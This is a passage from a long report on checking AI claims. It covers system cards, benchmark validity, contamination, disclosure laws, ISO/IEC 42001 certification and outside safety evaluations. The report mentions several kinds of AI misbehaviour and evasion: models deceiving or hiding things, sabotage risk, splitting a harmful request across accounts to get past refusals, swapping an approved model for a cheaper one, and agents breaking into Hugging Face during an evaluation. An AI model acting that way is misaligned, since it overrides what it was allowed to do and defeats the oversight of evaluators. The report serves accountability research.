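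The test is also small. If a model predicted 15 of 21 results correctly, or 71%, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might be no better than tossing a coin.

The second test, EUREKA-Bench, requires the model to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI calls it "a useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity, which it worries might lead to dangerous research that nobody anticipated. In the third, from Sequitur Research, the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Both tests sensibly avoid real pathogens, but the reader still has to judge how much a simulation with harmless organisms reveals about a real laboratory with dangerous ones.

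| Part of the card | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Whether the described method makes sense | The questions, the model's answers and the score |
| Sequitur's laboratory simulation | Whether Sequitur confirms the results, if it is willing to | That the simulation is realistic |
| Risk level under OpenAI's own framework | Whether the conclusion follows from the published results | That OpenAI ran the tests properly and left out nothing important |
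| Use of the models inside OpenAI | Very little | Nearly everything |

Public tests are easier to repeat. The card for the previous model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that anyone can download. A reader with access to the model could rerun the test, though the result might differ if OpenAI has since changed the model or its settings.

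Some claims are hard to interpret even if they are true. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. Suppose the old model complied with 4% of dangerous requests and the new one complies with 2%. The new model would be twice as safe by that measure, but someone who made 50 independent attempts would still have a 64% chance of at least one success.

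Companies have corrected their cards after publishing them. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, it removed a quotation that came from another model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Two days after publishing its June card, Anthropic replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures.

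These are mostly small mistakes, and the companies deserve credit for listing them. But an independent checker might have caught them before publication, and readers don't know how many others remain unnoticed.

### What developers leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often skipped those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. These developers ranged from large companies to hobbyists, so the study is a better guide to ordinary practice at the time than to frontier developers' cards today.

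The same researchers wrote detailed cards for some popular models that lacked them, and found a moderate effect on downloads. Users may have found the information helpful, or the cards may have made the models look more respectable. The download figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and there seems to be little other direct evidence of how buyers use cards.

The best-known measure of disclosure by large developers is an annual index that scores companies out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36.

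The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in disclosure, because the criteria changed and the later average includes new companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Among companies scored in both years, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost only 2 and Anthropic 5. The new criteria may explain part of these losses too, but some companies clearly disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs revealed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

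Most of the companies published many test results but too little detail about their methods for others to reproduce the results. Only some allowed outsiders to test their models before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

The index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether the information is true or the model is safe. Companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher than those that didn't, so the score also reflects reporting effort. The index is also becoming dated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced several times.

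Work from 2026 suggests that reporting is still patchy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of fairness, privacy and similar qualities. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 tests from cards, leaderboards, papers and company blogs, and found systematic gaps. It proposes a common record that shows where each result came from, whether others could reproduce it and whether it is comparable with other results.

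### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Even a complete and honest card is only as good as the tests it reports. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of school maths problems, and researchers use the share a model gets exactly right as a measure of multi-step reasoning. The benchmark has construct validity if a higher score is evidence of better reasoning.

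For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different researchers. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even modest evidence, such as a suggestion that the benchmark's design better captured what users wanted.

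Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused exam questions or other convenient material, which can make a test unrepresentative. The AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would not show that a language model can handle large numbers.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If a model gets 80% on a test with 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a rival with 82% may be no better. Very high scores also make models hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports an impressive 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, so the test can no longer show whether the next model is better.

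The review depends on judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers published research, so it doesn't show whether the private tests in recent system cards are better or worse.

### Safety scores that track capability

One way to examine construct validity is to compare benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability, such as mathematical reasoning, give similar results. Discriminant validity means that these tests agree with each other more than with tests of something else.

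In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a score for their general capability. For example, a model that knows more facts will do better on an honesty test that asks about common misconceptions, even if it is no more honest. A developer could then present gains in general capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

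In a broader follow-up study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They sorted the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, then compared how each benchmark ranked the models.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. A company could therefore do well on one test of a quality such as bias and poorly on another, and could honestly report either result. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, tests of knowledge often agreed with tests of reasoning as much as two tests of reasoning agreed with each other. In some cases, benchmarks with the same kind of questions or scoring agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject.

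BBQ tests models for bias with multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some passages contain the answer and others don't, in which case the model should say that it can't tell. Developers often report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, and this is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Desai and colleagues' most awkward finding for system cards is that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. This makes sense, because a model that reads carefully will get most of the answers right, even if its few mistakes all follow stereotypes.

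A weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Bias against women in hiring and slurs in generated stories are different problems, and a model might avoid one and not the other. The models whose size is public also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Across such a wide range, size alone could make many abilities rise together. The correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning might be weaker among just the frontier models, which are the ones most buyers compare.

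### Contamination and selective reporting

A valid benchmark can still give misleading scores if the model was trained on its questions. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated score may partly measure memorization of the test.

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how contamination affected scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. They wrote more than a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty and kept them private. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text, which suggests that memorisation was partly responsible. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a gap, so contamination didn't explain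 their ability to do school maths.

Developers can check their training data for contamination. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally got into the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. Readers of most cards can't do the same check because they don't have access to the training data.

Selective reporting can make a score misleading even when the model was not trained on the test questions. In April 2025 Meta announced that its model Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, as its announcement mentioned. The version it released to the public was ranked later and placed 32nd.

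Shivalika Singh and colleagues then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if every test is run properly. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. A model card that omits the other 26 scores can therefore overstate the model's performance even if every sentence in it is accurate.

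### What the law requires

Until recently, developers could choose whether to publish a card. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required a public report with each new frontier model. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

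Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of these risks and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The law does not require an audit, so a false card would probably be discovered through an employee, whom the law protects from retaliation, or after an accident. The ban also leaves out much of a typical card, including results on bias or medical advice, though general consumer-protection law may apply to those.

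New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office might check companies' statements more actively than a prosecutor would, but it has no track record yet.

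The European Union gives its regulator more power to check the claims in developers' documents. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give certain information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply even to developers who don't sign.

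Developers of the most capable models also send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards if they have signed the code. The public may get only a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to check whether a report is true, but they don't require it to check every report.

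### The case for cards

The best argument for cards is that they put companies' claims in writing, where others can test them. SOC 2 reports are confidential, but anyone can read a system card and compare it with the previous one.

Some people read these cards very critically. The day after OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) said in its headline that the model "admits it is better at hiding". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a later Anthropic card, disputes one of the company's judgements about the risks of autonomous AI in a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit". Both critics would have had less material to examine if the companies had published only advertisements.

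Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors could also use standard disclosures to price the risks of AI, which would reward careful developers. This would work only if the disclosures were comparable and somebody checked them. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

Legal liability may make cards more accurate, but it may also make them longer and vaguer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz says that much of a system card has to be there "in case something goes wrong". A company worried about lawsuits may prefer broad warnings to precise results, just as some New York employers apparently preferred no published audit to a bad one.

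A card's claims have to be specific to be useful in court. Investigators could count the annual reviews that TRUSTe had missed, but it would be much harder to disprove that a model is "significantly safer" than the last one. An auditor can check a developer's claim about how many of 1,000 dangerous requests its model refused if the developer keeps the requests and answers.

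## Management-system certificates and the EU AI Act's conformity checks

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes how a company manages its AI, whereas a system card describes a particular model. Anthropic, IBM and Amazon Web Services all have this certificate and mention it to corporate buyers, who mostly want to know whether an AI product is safe and reliable. The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on companies' procedures and documents, and for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, the developer checks its own compliance.

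### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks at

ISO (2025) defines an AI management system as the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, and the processes for achieving them. Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a guide from an American certifier, explains that a company seeking certification has to satisfy the standard's main clauses, such as those on leadership and planning, and apply the relevant controls from a list of 38 in an annex. The company decides which controls are relevant and gives its reasons in a "statement of applicability".

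Suppose a company sells a chatbot to banks. Certification would go roughly like this:

1. The company works out what harm the chatbot could do, such as inventing a fee or revealing a customer's balance.
2. It chooses controls to reduce these risks. For example, it might decide to test 500 answers before every release.
3. The auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether it is ready for a full audit.
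4. The auditor then interviews staff and looks at records, such as test reports for recent releases, to see whether the company does what it has written down.
5. The auditor returns every year, and the company needs a new certificate after three years.

The auditor doesn't have to ask the chatbot any questions. The standard also sets no maximum error rate, so a company that accepts 5% wrong answers can follow its own procedure as faithfully as one that accepts 0.1%. A good auditor would ask how the company justified 5%, but the certificate wouldn't show the figure.

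Aguardic's *ISO 42001 in the Wild* (2026) describes the evidence auditors want, including records of real incidents and of who approved each change to a model. Companies often control changes to their code but let anyone edit the chatbot's instructions, even though those edits can alter its behaviour just as much. Aguardic warns that a certified company's model can still invent facts or leak data. The warning is correct, though Aguardic sells software to prevent these failures and so has a reason to stress it.

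### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for certifiers, appeared in July 2025, after AWS and Anthropic had received their certificates. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces many of the standard's requirements in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist it uses to approve certifiers.

An auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year has to relate to AI. Certifiers can't advise the companies they certify on managing AI, carry out those companies' internal audits, or outsource the certification audit. These rules address the conflict of interest that arises when auditors check their own work, but not the one created by letting the audited company choose and pay its auditor.

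As with SOC 2, the company proposes the scope. The certifier must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks "relevant to the AI system". This should stop a company from leaving out the risky parts of a product, but it can still seek certification for one product and not another.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can do an adequate audit without that material, the audit goes ahead, and a buyer who sees only the certificate may not learn what the company withheld.

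### One certificate, line by line

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company, sells software that automates office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers Automation Anywhere's AI management system from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028.

| Part of the certificate | What it covers | What a customer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "All AI based automation software products" and services delivered to customers | How the company manages all of these products, including AI agents | That the auditor tested each product |
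| "Custom homegrown models and third party LLMs" | How the company manages its own models and other companies' language models | That the auditor examined the other companies' models |
| Hosting in cloud systems that Automation Anywhere manages | Products running on those systems | That the certificate also covers software running on the customer's own servers |
| Design, testing, support and other work by named departments | The staff who run the management system | That the auditor checked all of their work |
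| Statement of applicability, version 1.2, June 2025 | The controls the company had chosen by then | That the customer can see which controls those are |

The certificate's scope is broad, and Automation Anywhere deserves credit for including its agents and its use of outside models. But the "third party LLMs" in the certificate are Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex, AWS Bedrock and AWS SageMaker. These are cloud services that offer many models, so a customer can't tell from the certificate which model will process its invoices, and Automation Anywhere could switch models without changing the certificate.

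The certificate's small print says it shall "in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, whether or not they are in scope. ISO/IEC 42006 now requires certificates to state that they don't authorise the labelling of products. A customer who reads the whole page should understand these limits, but a logo on a sales slide doesn't include them.

Other certificates have much narrower or stranger scopes. Auditdata, a Danish company, holds one that covers its use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal work. A customer might mistakenly assume that it covers AI features in the company's products. LGAI Technological Center (2026), a Spanish certifier, issued Qualifyze an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope is an "Information Security Management System" supporting audit services, with no mention of AI. Perhaps someone copied the scope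 from a security certificate, but a buyer can't tell from it which AI systems the auditor considered.

AWS is more precise about what its certificate covers. The certificate originally covered four named services. AWS reported that an auditor's first yearly check, in November 2025, produced no findings. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association". A company that builds a medical chatbot on Bedrock, one of the four services, has to manage the chatbot's risks itself.

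### How IBM's models became "certified"

IBM's certificate shows how quickly people can confuse a company's procedures with its products. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* correctly states that the management system for its Granite language models is certified. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, also start with the management system, but then quote an IBM vice-president who calls Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar", which a model can't do because ISO 42001 applies to organisations.

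Crouse (2025) then wrote on a technology news site, in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, that the models themselves "are ISO 42001 certified". Crouse also wrote that Schellman, the certifier, had "assisted IBM with the certification", which makes an independent auditor sound like a consultant. Both articles quoted Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, calling the certificate a milestone for IBM Granite.

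A year later, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that customers might mistake limited findings for "a broader endorsement of the system" when major risks fall outside an audit's scope. The warning is sound, and certifiers could help by correcting their own clients' announcements. The general rules for certifying management systems require them to act when a client refers to its certificate misleadingly.

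Anthropic (2025) described its certificate more carefully, as independent validation that it had a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". That is close to what the auditor checks. But the certificate can remain valid if the company identifies a risk and decides to accept it.

### How people read AI labels

Researchers have done little direct work on what buyers think an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means, but they have studied labels for AI products. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. They used the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

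Each person in the survey chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing disease. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, read about the label, then rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

These increases may overstate the effect on real behaviour. The study had no control group, and participants gave ratings before and after seeing a label, so they could have guessed what the researchers expected. The AI systems were also imaginary, so participants risked nothing by trusting them.

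While 81% of participants preferred an AI with the label, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. At least a quarter therefore preferred the labelled AI without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns. Some interviewees pointed out that the label didn't cover how often the AI was right, and feared that it could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees said that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected, compared with 11 for security.

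*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, found that seals generally did not increase trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the organisation issuing the seal. If that is right, a famous certifier's name matters more to readers than the criteria, and it can make a narrow audit look broad.

### AIUC-1 adds tests of the product

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for AI products, has tried to fill the gap with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. These are systems that can act for their users, for example by issuing a refund. The standard has requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

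AIUC-1 requires outside testing as well as a policy audit. The testers try to trick an AI agent into breaking its rules and check whether it produces harmful answers, invents facts or misuses its tools. For a refund agent, they might pretend to be an angry customer with a forged receipt. The auditor would then have evidence of how the agent behaved in addition to its written policies.

In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' organisation behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering that adds AIUC-1's quarterly technical tests of AI agents to a SOC 2 report. Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and may profit from the offering, calls it a promising step.

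Quarterly tests are a big improvement on yearly visits. If a flaw appears at a random time, the next test will be about six and a half weeks away on average, compared with six months under a yearly schedule. But if the company updates its agent every week, testers will still see only four of the 52 versions it releases in a year.

Even if an agent resists all 1,000 attempts to trick it in testing, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence range. That would mean 300 failures in 100,000 similar attempts. Attackers may also invent tricks that the testers didn't try.

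Some companies have announced that they passed, but there seem to be no published figures on how many agents fail or whether certified agents cause less harm than others. Insurers could eventually provide these, and their claims records could yield a likelihood ratio like the rough one for Cyber Essentials. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes also has a good reason to want strict tests. But AIUC benefits when more companies buy certificates, so it has a reason to keep the tests easy enough to pass.

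### Who checks what under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, such as some lifts and toys. The second is AI for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. For AI in products such as lifts, the assessor checks these requirements as part of the product's usual approval procedure. For AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, the Act has two procedures of its own.

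| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | All Annex III purposes except biometrics, plus biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | Other biometric systems, plus any whose developers choose this route over self-assessment |
| Quality system | The developer confirms that its own system meets the Act | The notified body audits it and returns periodically |
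| Technical file | The developer checks it against the Act | The notified body examines it and can demand more evidence or tests |
| Product tests | The developer runs them | The notified body must run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it |
| Data and model | No outsider sees them | The notified body can examine relevant data and, as a last resort, the model |

Biometric systems here include software that identifies people from their faces or infers their emotions. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority replaces the notified body. In all cases, the developer signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

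In the EU, developers therefore self-assess the kind of hiring software that New York City makes employers audit. The developer has to do more than calculate impact ratios. It must look for bias in its data and test the software's accuracy, but no independent auditor has to confirm the results before the software goes on sale. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers restricted outside assessment at first because existing certifiers had limited experience with these risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other Annex III purposes.

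A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows it, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This saves the developer from arguing about what "appropriate" accuracy means, but it also makes the standard's weaknesses more important. For example, if a standard on data quality has no useful test for bias, a biased system can benefit from the presumption.

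An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption. The European standards bodies have been working on a separate quality-management standard for the Act, prEN 18286. Delays to such standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, there can be no evidence of how well the two procedures work in practice.

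### Could a PIP happen again?

The AI Act's notified-body procedure closely resembles the one that failed to expose PIP's use of industrial silicone in its implants. After approval, the notified body "may" test the AI system again during its periodic audits, and the 1993 directive used the same word about testing implants.

Annex VII doesn't require these audits to include the unannounced visits or product tests that the EU made compulsory for high-risk medical devices after the scandal. Like the old directive, the Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but doesn't give injured people a right to claim compensation from them.

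An AI company could do the equivalent of switching the gel by getting one model approved and then running a cheaper one for customers. The technical file would still accurately describe the approved model. An auditor could catch this by sending the questions in the file to the live service and comparing the answers, or by checking whether the company's computing bills are suspiciously low.

Cryptographic signatures can help customers verify models they download. Gauthier and Leist mention that IBM signs its Granite models, which lets a customer confirm that a file is the one IBM released. If a model stays on the seller's computers, the customer has no file to check.

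The Act also has safeguards that could catch a bad product that the first assessment missed. Developers must test their systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and keep the technical file for ten years. The systems must record events automatically, so an investigator can see what happened in use. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, can demand the technical file and the training data, and also the source code if other methods are insufficient. They can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous system. The maximum fines are the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

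These powers are stronger than those New York's inspectors have over hiring software, but they only help if authorities use them. The Act doesn't require authorities to test a minimum number of systems each year, and New York's experience suggests that an authority that waits for complaints will receive few.

The duty to report incidents has the same weakness. A developer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if someone died, and within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. This should work well when a machine injures someone, but it will work less well when nobody notices the harm at the time. The recorded rupture rate of PIP's implants, for example, looked normal for seven years. Discrimination can count as a serious incident under the Act, but people may be able to detect it only by comparing thousands of decisions.

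### Products that change every week

The best argument for checking a company's procedures is that AI products change too fast for other checks to keep up. By the time an auditor has finished testing a chatbot, the company may have changed the chatbot's model, its instructions and the documents it searches. Aguardic argues that buyers in regulated industries care more about whether the seller can keep a model safe as it changes than about whether the model is safe in the abstract.

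An example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a company releases an update every week and one in 20 contains a serious flaw, which makes 2.6 flawed updates a year. An outside test once a year examines only one version, so it will probably miss all of them. An internal review of every update that catches 80% of the flawed ones will let through only about one every two years.

The AI Act makes a similar allowance for change. A developer needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Without this exception, the developer might have to repeat the assessment every few days, or stop making improvements, including safety fixes.

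The argument depends on how many flaws the internal review catches. If it catches only 20%, customers will get about two flawed updates a year, and the auditor may see equally tidy records of weekly meetings and signatures. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to judge whether the management system is effective, but largely by whether it has met objectives the company set for itself. An auditor could measure the review directly by slipping in a few deliberately flawed updates and counting how many the staff stop, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI Act requires this test.

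## Safety tests of frontier models by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators of frontier models test the model itself, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can complete an audit without ever using the company's chatbot. The evaluators try to find out whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users. Most readers of the results want to know whether the model, and the company behind it, will cause serious harm, but the evaluators can report only what the model did in particular tests, usually over a few weeks and on terms the company agreed to.

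### Who does the testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the field employs a few hundred people full-time, mostly at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. METR, a non-profit with 21 to 50 staff, measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews companies' assessments of their own risks. Apollo Research, with 15 to 20 staff, tests mainly for deception, and SecureBio covers biological risks. The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The institute and its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

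Some of these tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do at its best, such as finding a security flaw in a program. Others measure propensity, meaning what it tends to do, such as lying about a task it failed to finish. Evaluators test both with benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that would get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. But these people have also seen the contracts and worked under the deadlines, and they are the only source for some details of current practice.

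### Access, time and publication

Most evaluators have "black-box" access: they send the model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few, such as METR, Apollo and the government institutes, have sometimes also seen a model's written reasoning or tested a version without its usual safeguards. Testing that version shows what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely or never see the training data or the model's internal workings.

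Outside evaluators also have little time. Early access seldom starts more than a few weeks before launch, and evaluators often have only days, some of which they lose to technical problems. Companies limit how many questions evaluators can send, update the model halfway through and sometimes substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy, all of which can invalidate earlier results. Companies often refuse to promise that they won't train on the evaluators' questions, so the next model may have been trained on the test.

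The company and the evaluator negotiate a confidential contract that covers scope, access and what the evaluator may publish. Outsiders rarely see these terms. Some system cards mention outside testing without naming the testers, and Google DeepMind usually doesn't name them. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may worry about losing access to the next model. Readers can't check whether evaluators have softened their findings, though none of this shows that they have. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether even Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

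An evaluator can help with the secrecy problem by reading material that a developer withholds from the public. METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's own models would sabotage its work. METR read the unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published one were reasonable.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit can support. The costs they give are their own very rough estimates.

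| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of the model, plus some internal information about it | Gaps between policy and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's workings, internal documents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
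| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review among the first audits to reach it. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year if companies invested in it. With much less confidence, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

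One example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that in three weeks of testing "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The worst behaviour that evaluators find in three weeks is only a minimum for how badly the system can behave, and attackers with six months may find something worse. The conclusion therefore doesn't show that the system can't reliably assist with such attacks.

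At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, much as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's documents. Even at AAL-2, the auditor can expect to catch sloppiness but not well-planned deception. To rule out deception like PIP's use of industrial silicone, an auditor would need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle to outside audits than money. Any company that trains frontier models can afford a few million dollars a year, but only a few hundred people can do the work, and a multi-year audit of each large developer would occupy a good share of them.

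### Why testing a model doesn't audit a company

An evaluator can be right about a model and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

1. The evaluator tests the best-known product, while the company uses a more dangerous model internally and gives it wider permissions.
2. The company changes something around the model after the test, such as a filter or the tools the model can use.
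3. Each part is safe, but the combination isn't. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request but answer if someone splits it into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts.
4. The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model aren't. A thief who copies the model can run it without any of the company's filters.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, illustrate the third problem. The manufacturer had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots hadn't learned how to respond when it went wrong. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) discusses these crashes and cites a finding that about 57% of measures for responsible AI examine the model and only 3% examine the full system. Davis and colleagues also found 58 documents on auditing how the parts of an AI system work together,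 about two-thirds of which proposed an approach without applying it. They ran their searches in late 2024, so newer work may be better.

A company's decisions can matter as much as its software. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, *The New York Times* later reported that staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that the company had ignored them. Evaluators who only send questions to a model can't discover such warnings.

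An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has the opposite weakness, because it covers the company but not the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models, the computing hardware and the way the company makes decisions. They include hardware because unexplained use of computing power could reveal a model that nobody told the auditor about. This is like checking PIP's gel purchases against its output.

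### Biology scores and the laboratory

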